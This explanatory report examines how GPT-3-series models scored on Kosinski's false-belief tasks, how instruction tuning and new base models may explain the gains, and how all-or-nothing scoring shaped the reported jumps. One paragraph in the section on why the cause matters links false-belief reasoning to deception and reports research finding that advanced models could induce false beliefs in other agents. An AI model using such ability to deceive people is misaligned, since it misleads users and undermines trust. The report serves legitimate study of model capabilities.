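# Instruction tuning and the sudden gains on false-belief tasks in the GPT-3 model series

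## False-belief tests and the GPT-3 models that took them

A false-belief task is a short story in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Developmental psychologists have used these tasks since the 1980s to find out when children acquire a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict what they will do. In February 2023, a preprint by the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski, now titled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models had gone from failing these tasks to passing them within about a year. Other researchers dispute how large the change was and whether it holds up under stricter tests. They also disagree about its cause, because OpenAI had changed several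 things about the models in the meantime.

### The two classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first of the two tasks in 1983. Psychologists now call it the unexpected transfer task, or the "Maxi" or "Sally–Anne" test after the characters in well-known versions. In one story Kosinski gave to language models, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. John comes home and wants to play with the cat.

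The cat is in the box, but John did not see the move and last saw the cat in the basket. The correct answer to "Where is the cat?" is therefore the box, and the correct answer to "Where will John look?" is the basket. A respondent who tracks only the cat's location will say "box" both times. Young children typically make this mistake rather than guessing at random.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If John had stayed in the room, his belief would match the facts, and a respondent could answer "box" without thinking about John at all.

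A correct answer to the false-belief story does not prove that the respondent followed John's point of view. It could also come from always naming the place where the object started, or from assuming that the character in such a story must be mistaken. Researchers therefore add true-belief controls, which are versions of the story changed just enough to make the character's belief correct. The table applies two simple rules to the cat story and to the three controls that Kosinski wrote for it.

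| Version of the story | Where John will look | Answer from the rule "name where the cat is" | Answer from the rule "name where John put the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat (false belief) | basket | box (wrong) | basket (right) |
| John watches Mark move the cat | box | box (right) | basket (wrong) |
| John is away, but Mark phones to tell him about the move | box | box (right) | basket (wrong) |
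| Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket | basket | basket (right) | basket (right) |

Neither rule gives the right answer in all four versions. The rule that ignores John passes every control but fails the false-belief story, while the rule about the starting place passes the false-belief story but fails two of the controls. A high score on only the controls or only the false-belief stories therefore means little. Kosinski also ran each story with box and basket swapped, in case a model was simply more likely to answer with one of the two words.

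Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced the unexpected contents task in 1987. It is also called the Smarties task, after the sweets box they showed to children. The child expects sweets, finds out that the box holds something else, and then has to say what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in it. In a written version by Kosinski, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but does not open the bag, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In the control versions, Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag really contains.

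In the 1987 experiment, a child first holds the false belief and then discovers the mistake. The written version of this task omits that experience. It includes what the bag contains and what is written on the label, and the language model has to infer Sam's belief from statements about what she has and has not seen.

Children start passing these tasks during the preschool years. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies by Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson, children younger than about three and a half answered wrongly more often than chance would predict, while those older than four answered correctly more often than chance. Kosinski took his benchmarks for three-, six- and seven-year-olds from this meta-analysis, and it is the source of comparisons between GPT models and "six-year-old children". The same percentage does not mean the same performance for a model and a group of children.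 The children's figures are average success rates, usually on one or two questions per story, while Kosinski, in his later versions, counted a task as solved only if a model answered sixteen prompts correctly. He called this stricter than the usual practice in studies of people.

### How a text model takes the test

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Researchers can score a false-belief task using either the probabilities themselves or the text the model produces.

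In the first method, the researcher ends the story with an unfinished sentence, such as "John will look for the cat in the", and compares the probability of "basket" with that of "box". OpenAI's original interface made this possible. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021), which used the same service, reports that users could either sample text or request the probabilities of up to 100 of the most likely next tokens.

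The second method depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program picks each token with a probability proportional to p raised to the power 1/T, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At T = 1, it follows the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it picks the most likely token more and more often, and at T = 0 it always does. Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 60 percent and "box" 40 percent. The program will write "basket" in about six runs out of ten at T = 1, about seven at T = 0.4, and all ten at T = 0.

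Studies of theory of mind in these models sampled replies in different ways. Kosinski set the temperature to 0 and phrased his prompts so that the first word of the reply would give the answer, which a program could then grade. He checked irregular replies by hand and accepted about 1 percent of them as correct. To measure how firm GPT-4's answers to the example stories were, he also drew 1,000 replies at temperature 1 and counted them. "Basket" followed the sentence about John in 99.4 percent of these and "box" in 0.6 percent. Counting replies gives only an estimate, with a margin of about 3 percentage points when the model is evenly split, but it was practical for a chat model at the time. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* still listed token probabilities among the features that its chat interface lacked. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models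 via Prompting* (2023) let the models write up to 150 tokens, enough for a few sentences of explanation, at a temperature of 0.4.

These details can change the apparent size of an improvement. Suppose that one release gives the correct word a probability of 48 percent and the wrong word 52 percent, and that the next release reverses the two figures. At temperature 0, the score on that story goes from zero to full marks, although each probability has moved by only four points. If many stories are this close to even, a small change in the model will produce a large jump in the total score. But not every sudden gain is a product of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined tasks on which models stay at the level of guessing for a long time and then improve, and found that the pattern remained when continuous measures replaced all-or-nothing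 ones. That study did not cover GPT-3's answers to false-belief stories, so whether scoring explains the gains on those stories has to be settled separately.

A model can also fail because it does not treat the prompt as a question. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave standard language tests to six OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci, had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, the share of davinci's replies that they could grade fell steeply on most datasets. A low score for such a model may reflect the prompt's format more than the skill being tested. Unfinished sentences avoid much of this problem, because the model was trained to continue text. Even so, Kosinski had to put the words "Complete the following story:" before the stories for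 the two chat models, though not for the others.

### Base models, fine-tuning and human feedback

OpenAI built its models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss −Σ log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the words that actually came next. This procedure does not reward the model for following requests. A base model given a question may answer it, or may just as easily continue with four more questions, as a page of exam exercises would.

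The later stages turn a base model into one that follows requests. Here, "instruction tuning" refers to all of these stages, although some researchers use the term only for supervised tuning and treat reinforcement learning separately. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) separates models similarly to how this report does, distinguishing base models from instruction-tuned models, which often also undergo reinforcement learning.

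Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and differs only in the training text. People write examples of good responses to requests, and the model learns to give those responses high probability. OpenAI used a variant it called FeedME (short for "Feedback Made Easy," according to Ye and colleagues). Human labelers rated the overall quality of outputs from existing models on a seven-point scale. OpenAI then fine-tuned the new model on human-written demonstrations and the outputs that had scored seven.

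Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes a longer route, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2022 in the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models:

1. Contractors write demonstrations, and the developer fine-tunes a base model on them.
2. The tuned model writes several responses to the same request, and contractors rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. If r is the score, x the request, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the other one, training lowers −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability.
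3. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the first model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed collection of texts, while RLHF has it write its own texts and trains it towards those that a reward model scores highly. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data to AI developers, describes the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 as a change from imitating good examples to optimizing against a reward model.

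The distinction between FeedME and RLHF is less clear than their definitions suggest. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that the highly rated samples used in FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them had gone through RLHF, FeedME passed on part of its effect by imitation. For months, many outside researchers also assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Ouyang and colleagues had described RLHF under the name InstructGPT, and OpenAI used the same name for models in its public interface that it had trained with FeedME.

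### The lineage of the GPT-3 models

The correction came from OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", a web page that the company put up around the end of 2022 and has since withdrawn. The page matched the model names in the public interface to training methods. Researchers who relied on it recorded its contents in their own work. Ye and colleagues reproduced the lineage model by model, and *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same chain from code-davinci-002 through text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, citing a copy of the index from 15 January 2023.

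| Model | Public release | Built on | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | nothing earlier; the largest GPT-3 base model | none |
| text-davinci-001 | before text-davinci-002 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | a descendant of GPT-3, with text and code in its training data; the base of the GPT-3.5 series | none that OpenAI described |
| text-davinci-002 | early 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
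| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | text-davinci-002, as an improved version | RLHF with PPO |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003, according to Ye and colleagues | demonstrations and RLHF, then optimization for chat |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | RLHF; few details published |

The important division is between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, because they rest on different base models. The first is based on davinci, which OpenAI trained by the end of 2020. The second is based on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained later on natural language and billions of lines of public source code. Users had no public sign of this change, because the names suggest two versions of one product and OpenAI did not use the name GPT-3.5 in public until the index appeared. It is not known how else the two pretraining runs differed. Ye and colleagues drew the arrow from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5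 as a dashed line in their family tree because OpenAI's documentation gave no specific information about the difference.

Only some comparisons between these models can isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Two that can are davinci with text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, because each pairs a base model with the tuned model made from it. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 share the same named tuning method but have different bases. Davinci and text-davinci-002 differ in both base and tuning, so a gain between them could come from the new base, from FeedME or from the two together. The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 comes closest to a test of reinforcement learning, though the phrase "improved version" does not make clear whether OpenAI continued from the finished text-davinci-002 or went back to the shared base.

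OpenAI warned in the index that models made by the same method might have been trained on different data, because it generally used the best datasets available at the time of training. This weakens all of these comparisons. OpenAI trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME, but possibly on different data. The training data for text-davinci-003 may also have differed from its predecessor's in ways unrelated to PPO.

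Kosinski's eleven models did not include the base model code-davinci-002. His results can show that a later model did better than an earlier one, but without the base model they cannot separate the effect of the new pretraining from the effect of the tuning.

Results on other kinds of task make the omission look serious. Ye and colleagues did test code-davinci-002, on 21 datasets unrelated to beliefs. In one, the model must judge whether a reviewer is positive or negative about a particular feature of a laptop. With three worked examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 answered 97 percent of the questions correctly and text-davinci-002, the tuned model made from it, about 85 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the researchers ran the base model on only 100 items. The tuned model did better at judging whether two sentences mean the same and at working out what a pronoun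 refers to, and about as well or worse on the other tasks. Text-davinci-003 performed roughly as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made responses more human-like without adding much to the model's grasp of the tasks. Results on false-belief stories could be different, but nobody can simply assume that instruction tuning was the source of whatever the newer models could do.

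### Names, sizes and retirement dates

The names in the research literature are looser than those in the table. Kosinski writes "GPT-3-davinci-002" and "GPT-3-davinci-003" for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* shortens them to "Davinci-2" and "Davinci-3". Kosinski's "GPT-3-davinci-001" is harder to identify. He dates it to May 2020, which fits the base model davinci, but the number belongs to text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned model. This ambiguity matters for any claim about tuning, because the series could start with either a base model or a tuned one.

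Sources also disagree on when text-davinci-002 was released. Kosinski gives January 2022. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) reports that OpenAI released code-davinci-002 and a new text model together on 15 March 2022, but calls the text model text-davinci-003, which did not exist until that November. Depending on which date is right, text-davinci-003 came eight or ten months after text-davinci-002.

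The model names are also easy to confuse because in July 2023 OpenAI announced a new model called davinci-002, which is different from text-davinci-002. OpenAI's model page describes davinci-002 as a replacement for the old GPT-3 base models, without training in following instructions. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through Azure, called it "a smaller, faster model". The name "davinci-002" therefore usually refers to an instruction-tuned model in papers from early 2023, but to a base model in later work. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, for example, uses the new davinci-002 as its main model without instruction tuning.

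The sizes that studies give for these models are largely estimates from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's 2020 research paper described GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, but the model names in the public interface did not include parameter counts. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, ran the interface models on benchmarks from that paper to find the closest matches. Davinci scored 74.8, 70.2, 78.1 and 80.4 percent on four measures, against 76.2, 70.2, 78.9 and 81.0 percent for the published 175-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive but not ironclad. It also covers only the original base models, and matching benchmark scores cannot establish the size of a later model that was trained differently.

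Published guesses about the size of gpt-3.5-turbo conflict. Kosinski lists it at 175 billion parameters, whereas Ye and colleagues suspected it was smaller and offered this as a reason for its weaker results on some tasks. OpenAI charged a tenth as much for it as for text-davinci-003, which would fit a smaller model but could have other causes. The Decoder, a news site on artificial intelligence, reported that GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company withheld altogether. False-belief scores therefore cannot be plotted reliably against size for some of these models, or at all for GPT-4.

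Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiments on the original models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and lists code-davinci-002 under both 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. According to *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Microsoft let existing customers keep text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 until 14 June 2024. OpenAI has since retired their replacements too. It scheduled the new davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and the remaining standard versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for 23 October, and by November 2026 none of them were on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI never released the parameters of these models, so they can't be tested elsewhere, and later researchers have had to study open models with documented training instead.

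### Why the cause matters

Whether anyone could have predicted the improvement depends partly on its source. Scaling trends relate a base model's pretraining loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If false-belief performance is emergent in this sense, a developer could watch the loss during pretraining and know roughly when to start testing. Instruction tuning has no comparable curve to watch, and it can change what a model does between two releases that share a base, so a developer who had tested only the base model would miss the change. Attributing a false belief to someone is also one component of deceiving them. Thilo Hagendorff reported in "Deception abilities emerged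 in large language models" (PNAS, 2024) that the most advanced models of the time could induce false beliefs in other agents, while earlier models could not.

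## Kosinski's forty tasks: the reported jump and its revisions

Kosinski's battery consists of forty false-belief tasks, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. He published several versions of the results between February 2023 and October 2024, and the scores fell steeply. Text-davinci-003 solved 93 percent of the tasks in the first version and 20 percent in the last. The order of the models hardly changed, but the size of the gain from one model to the next did, as did the point in the series where most of the gain appeared.

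### How the battery works

A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. Kosinski wanted new characters, containers and places because the classic versions have circulated in psychology for decades and are probably in the training data of most large language models. The models he tested had learned from text collected before September 2021, and he first reported on the stories in February 2023, so the models probably had not memorised these particular stories, though they could have memorised the plot of the Sally–Anne test.

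Each story ends in an unfinished sentence, which allowed Kosinski to grade hundreds of thousands of replies by their first word. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), the first version of the study, gave each story three such endings. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". One ending has her look inside and see what the bag is full of, which checks whether the model has followed the facts. Another begins "She believes that the bag is full of". In the last, Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating whatever she thinks is in it.

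Kosinski added the last ending because merely mentioning a belief can suggest that it is wrong. Text-davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent after the direct ending and 82 percent after the indirect one. Both answers count as correct, because at temperature 0 only the most likely word matters.

Every story also had a reversed version, such as one where the bag was full of chocolate and labelled "popcorn". This brought each task to six prompts, and Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got all six right. A model that picked one of the two words at random would solve a task once in 64 tries on average.

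He ran two further checks on text-davinci-003. For the first, he shuffled the words of each example story 10,000 times and followed each shuffled version with the intact prompts. The model gave the right combination of three answers for about 3 percent of the scrambled popcorn stories and 11 percent of the scrambled cat stories, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. Its most common response to the scrambled cat story was "basket" all three times. Word counts alone therefore do not explain its success on the real stories, but the check rules out little else. For example, a model that relied on a simple rule such as "if the character has not looked inside, name what is on the label" would also fail on scrambled text, because the rule depends on intact sentences.

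For the second check, Kosinski revealed the stories one sentence at a time and measured the model's probabilities after each. He extended the cat story so that Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John would look in the basket then fell from 80 to 10 percent. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away. On this story at least, the model was not simply naming the place where John had put the cat. The first version of the battery had no comparable test for the other stories.

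### The by-product argument

Kosinski argues that the models acquired the ability as a by-product of getting better at language. They are trained to predict text, and people often write about characters who know and want different things. His example is the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy". To make sense of it, a reader has to understand that Floriane's view of Akasha may differ from Virginie's, and that Akasha may not be happy. Keeping track of such differences helps a model predict the next words, so training should favour this ability even though nobody designed the model to have it.

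He supported this with findings that language ability and theory of mind correlate in children, that people with very little early exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and that the brain regions involved in the two overlap. He also pointed to skills that other networks had picked up unintentionally, such as counting in networks trained to process images. Finally, he saw no sign that the developers had built the ability in, and no research showing that anyone knew how to. He put the claim more strongly in remarks quoted in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), saying that human speech reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so a model that predicts speech must model these processes, and that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind".

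This suggests that tracking beliefs would be useful to a language model, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model has learned to do so or has found a simpler way to predict the same words. The argument is also about pretraining, whereas the GPT-3 models with the high scores had all gone through instruction tuning too. If Kosinski is right about the mechanism, base models should also show the improvement, but his choice of models did not let him test this for the GPT-3.5 series.

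In the February 2023 version, Kosinski considered whether the models were exploiting patterns in language without tracking anyone's beliefs. He thought this would be extraordinary, because it would mean that the stories contained regularities that neither he nor the psychologists who designed the tests had noticed. It would also cast doubt on decades of research on people, who might be using the same regularities. But a simple program could have answered all six prompts of every unexpected contents task in the first battery correctly by always giving the real contents when asked about the bag and the label when asked about Sam. It would fail the true-belief controls that Kosinski added later.

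Kosinski's wording became more careful over time. He wrote in the first title that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged", and in the abstract of the PNAS version that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as an unintended by-product.

### The scores in each version

The table gives the percentage of the forty tasks that each model solved. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | August 2023 | Final version, 2024 |
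|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | about 30 | about 40 | 10 | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 93 | 90 | 35 | 20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | not tested | not tested | 35 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| Scenarios per task | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The zero for text-davinci-001 is based on Kosinski's statement in the final abstract that older models solved no tasks. In both early versions of the paper, BLOOM, an open model about the same size as the largest GPT-3, did about as well as text-davinci-001. The March 2023 figure for GPT-4 is for the model released that month, and the later figures are for the June 2023 release.

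The February abstract made the large improvement from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 look more abrupt than the results did. Kosinski wrote there that models published before 2022 had "virtually no ability" to solve the tasks. But text-davinci-001, which he dated to 2020, solved about 30 percent of them, far more than guessing would achieve.

The comparison with children also changed. In February, Kosinski compared text-davinci-003's score of 93 percent to the performance of nine-year-olds, using a 2012 study by Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and Virginia Slaughter. In March, he switched to the 2001 meta-analysis and matched the same model to seven-year-olds. Its score had dropped by only about three points, so most of the two-year difference comes from the choice of reference study. In the final version, GPT-4 scored 75 percent, level with six-year-olds, and text-davinci-003 scored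 well below that.

### Why the scores fell

Two changes caused the decline, and each lowered text-davinci-003's score by about the same number of percentage points. Following reviewers' recommendations, Kosinski reworded the stories in June and November 2023 to remove features that might give the answer away. He also added the three true-belief controls to each task. With a reversed version of each story, a task now had eight scenarios. Each scenario had one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, for a total of 16 prompts per task and 640 overall. The final version replaced the direct "She believes" ending with one in which Sam calls a friend to say what is in the bag she has just found.

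On the reworded false-belief stories alone, without any controls, text-davinci-003 solved 60 percent of the tasks, down from 90 percent in March. Stricter counting cannot explain this part of the decline, because each task in this comparison had only four prompts, compared with six in the early versions. Either the new wording or the new belief prompt must have made the stories harder for the model.

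In February, the popcorn story contained the sentence "She cannot see what is inside the bag." When Kosinski revealed the story one sentence at a time, "chocolate" and "popcorn" were about equally probable until this sentence appeared. The probability of "chocolate" then moved to about 80 percent and that of "popcorn" to about 15. In the revised story, Sam does not open the bag or look inside. A human reader draws the same conclusion from either wording, but the February wording makes Sam's ignorance explicit. If text-davinci-003 relied on that statement, it would have lost points on the revised stories. Kosinski did not report a separate score for this change, so the connection is a guess.

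The controls then lowered text-davinci-003's score from 60 percent to 20 percent. Kosinski concluded that some older models might have solved the false-belief stories by relying on language patterns that failed on the controls. GPT-4's score fell much less between the March version and the final one, from 95 to 75 percent, which he took as a sign that its answers were more robust.

The fall from 60 to 20 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controls also quadrupled the number of prompts. If text-davinci-003 had a 60 percent chance of passing each type of scenario together with its reversal, and its mistakes were independent across types, it would pass all four types in about 13 percent of the tasks (0.6⁴), which is less than the 20 percent it actually solved. A drop of this size could therefore occur even if the controls were no harder for the model than the false-belief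 stories. Showing that the model wrongly attributes false beliefs would require its score on the controls alone, and preferably a count of the controls on which it gave the false-belief answer.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a gain

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the apparently sudden jumps in ability reported as models grew came from the choice of metric. Under this kind of scoring, an answer counts only when every part of it is right, so a model that gets each of n parts right with probability p scores pⁿ. The score stays near zero while p rises through most of its range, then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems, replacing exact match with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, the sudden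 gain became a smooth one.

Each task in Kosinski's final battery has n = 16 prompts. If a model has the same accuracy p on every prompt and its errors are independent, it solves a share p¹⁶ of the tasks, so p is the sixteenth root of its score. The table applies this to the final results. For the last column, the assumption is instead that the model makes mistakes only on the eight prompts about beliefs and none on the eight about the facts.

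| Model | Tasks solved | Accuracy per prompt, if all 16 are equally hard | Accuracy per belief prompt, if the model never gets the facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 5% | 83% | 69% |
| text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 98% | 96% |

The scores of 5, 20 and 75 percent appear to accelerate, rising by 15 points and then by 55. The two gains are about eight points each in the third column, and 13 and 15 points in the last. So a steady improvement on individual prompts would be enough to produce the pattern in Kosinski's results. For the six prompts of the February version, the same calculation converts 30, 70 and 93 percent into about 82, 94 and 99 percent per prompt.

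Very low scores carry very little information. A model that answers 75 percent of prompts correctly would be expected to solve fewer than one of the forty tasks, and so would a model that guesses. The zero for text-davinci-001 in the final version is compatible with either. It shows that the model fell short of a very demanding standard, but not that it lacked the ability.

These figures assume that the prompts in a task are independent, which they are not. They all concern the same characters and objects, and a model that misreads a story will often misread its variants. More importantly, a model that follows a simple rule makes its mistakes in a fixed pattern. A model that ignores the character and always names the real contents of the bag gets only two prompts wrong, the belief prompts of the false-belief story and its reversal. It answers 14 of 16 prompts correctly in every task (87.5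 percent) without attributing a false belief to anyone.

All-or-nothing scoring correctly gives this model zero. Partial credit would place it between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in the third column of the table. The strict rule is therefore useful here in a way that it isn't in arithmetic, where a partly correct answer usually reflects partial skill. Neither an average over all prompts nor a count of solved tasks describes the models well. It would be better to report each model's accuracy separately for facts, false beliefs and true beliefs. Researchers can calculate these figures from the model responses that Kosinski posted in a public repository alongside the first version of the study.

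Temperature 0 adds another threshold. In one of the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label. When Kosinski drew 1,000 replies to this control from GPT-4 at temperature 1, 88.5 percent correctly had Sam tell her friend about popcorn, and 11.5 percent had her report chocolate. At temperature 0, this control counts as correct. He published such percentages for ten of the sixteen prompts in this task. If replies to different prompts are independent, GPT-4 at temperature 1 would get all ten right about 87 percent of the time. Its answers to this story were mostly stable, but its perfect score does not reflect the weaker result on this control.

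The most relevant reply to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo here is the 2024 work on pretraining loss described earlier, which found sudden gains that persisted after a change of metric. For the GPT-3 series, the calculation shows that the improvement could have been smooth, but confirming whether it was would require the prompt-level data.

Kosinski describes the final results as gradual progress within the davinci family rather than a sudden leap, and attributes the "gradual improvement in performance" to growing language proficiency. He also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on unexpected contents and unexpected transfer tasks, and takes this to mean that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But with eleven models, several of them scoring zero on both kinds of task and GPT-4 scoring far above the rest, almost any two language tests would correlate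 strongly. The single ability could just as well be general skill at reading short stories.

### The steps between models

Kosinski's label for the oldest large GPT-3 model suggests a tuned model, but the date he gives suggests a base model. The February version gives the full name as "text-davinci-001". The name is better evidence than the date, because a program had to send the exact model name to OpenAI's interface to get a reply. His labels for smaller models follow the same pattern, and OpenAI's model index also listed text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 under FeedME. Most likely, then, the series contains no base GPT-3 of the largest size, and even the gain from GPT-2 to text-davinci-001 reflects both a much larger model and instruction tuning.

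If Kosinski tested BLOOM itself, a large base model, its tie with text-davinci-001 would suggest that FeedME did little to improve performance on these stories, although the two models were trained on very different text. But he may have tested BLOOMz, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. That is the label in a chart of the early results that he reprinted in the supplement to a later version of the paper.

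Text-davinci-002 was tuned with the same FeedME method as text-davinci-001 but had a new base model. In the February 2023 version of Kosinski's paper, the gain from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 was about 40 percentage points, the largest in the series. In the March version it was about 30. In the August version, after Kosinski had added the controls, both models solved 10 percent of the tasks, and in the final version the gain was two tasks out of forty. The February and March results alone would suggest that the new base model was the main cause of the gain, unless the tuning data had also improved.

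One way to reconcile these results is that the new base model made text-davinci-002 much better at completing a standard false-belief story, but hardly better at recognising when a changed detail makes the standard answer wrong. Alternatively, text-davinci-002 may have improved on the controls, but the strict scoring hid it. A task counts as solved only if the model answers all 16 prompts correctly, so a model can improve considerably while still solving almost no tasks.

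The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which introduced reinforcement learning with PPO, is the only one within the GPT-3 series that brought a clear gain in all four versions (about 23 points, then 20, 25 and 15). It is the best support for the view that RLHF improved performance on these tasks. The gain in the final version is still small in absolute terms, from two solved tasks to eight. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this difference, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models answered the same tasks. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the results for each task.

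A real gain at this step could also have come from newer training data and may have little to do with beliefs. If text-davinci-003 mainly got better at answering the prompts about the facts, it would have solved more tasks without getting better at taking Sam's point of view. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that the model performed much like its predecessor on most other language tasks.

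Gpt-3.5-turbo, which was further tuned for chat, scored exactly the same as text-davinci-003 in both the August version and the final version. More training of this kind was evidently not enough to raise the score. But gpt-3.5-turbo may also have been a smaller model, and the loss from its smaller size could have cancelled out a gain from the tuning.

In the March 2023 version, GPT-4 scored five points more than text-davinci-003, because both were close to the maximum. In the final version, it was 55 points ahead. The largest gain in Kosinski's results thus moved from the beginning of 2022, when the base model is known to have changed, to the spring of 2023, when almost everything changed at once. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review of the field, lists model size, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt as factors that seem to affect performance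 on such tasks. Kosinski gave no worked examples, and his results do not separate the effects of the other two factors.

A different explanation is that developers trained the models on such tasks on purpose. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's paper, that the "sudden jump in performance in newer models" makes explicit training or engineering likely. They proposed testing for this with stories that resemble false-belief tasks but contain no false belief, for example because the container is transparent and the character can see what is in it. A model trained on the tasks should wrongly attribute a false belief to the character. They also noted that both the training text and the human feedback come from people who have a theory of mind. A model might therefore pass the tasks by pattern recognition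 alone, even without deliberate training on them.

A sudden jump is weak evidence of deliberate training. How sudden the jump appears depends largely on the version of the battery and the scoring, and a new base model can also produce a large gain between releases. OpenAI could not have trained the GPT-3 models on Kosinski's published tasks, because it released text-davinci-003 three months before he made his study public. It could still have included classic false-belief stories among its demonstrations or rated outputs, but outside researchers cannot check because OpenAI never published the full set of either.

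## Ullman's eight altered stories and the dispute over what they show

Kosinski printed two of his forty stories in full, one about Sam's bag of popcorn and one about John's cat, to show how text-davinci-003 reached the right answers. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman rewrote both so that the right answers changed, and found that the model mostly kept giving the original answers. He concluded that theory of mind had probably not emerged in such models.

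Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, posted the paper on 16 February 2023 and its fifth version on 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. In *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, an article for Discover magazine, Cottier (2023) quoted him as saying that Kosinski's claim would be "a watershed moment" if it were true. The article also gave the impression that Ullman had altered all of Kosinski's tasks and tested several models, but his paper covers only two stories and one model, text-davinci-003, which he and Kosinski both called GPT-3.5.

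### The eight stories

Ullman kept Kosinski's unfinished sentences and compared the probabilities of the two candidate words. Each story has a direct prompt that mentions a belief ("She believes that the bag is full of", "John thinks that the cat is in the") and an indirect prompt that does not ("She loves eating", "John will look for the cat in the").

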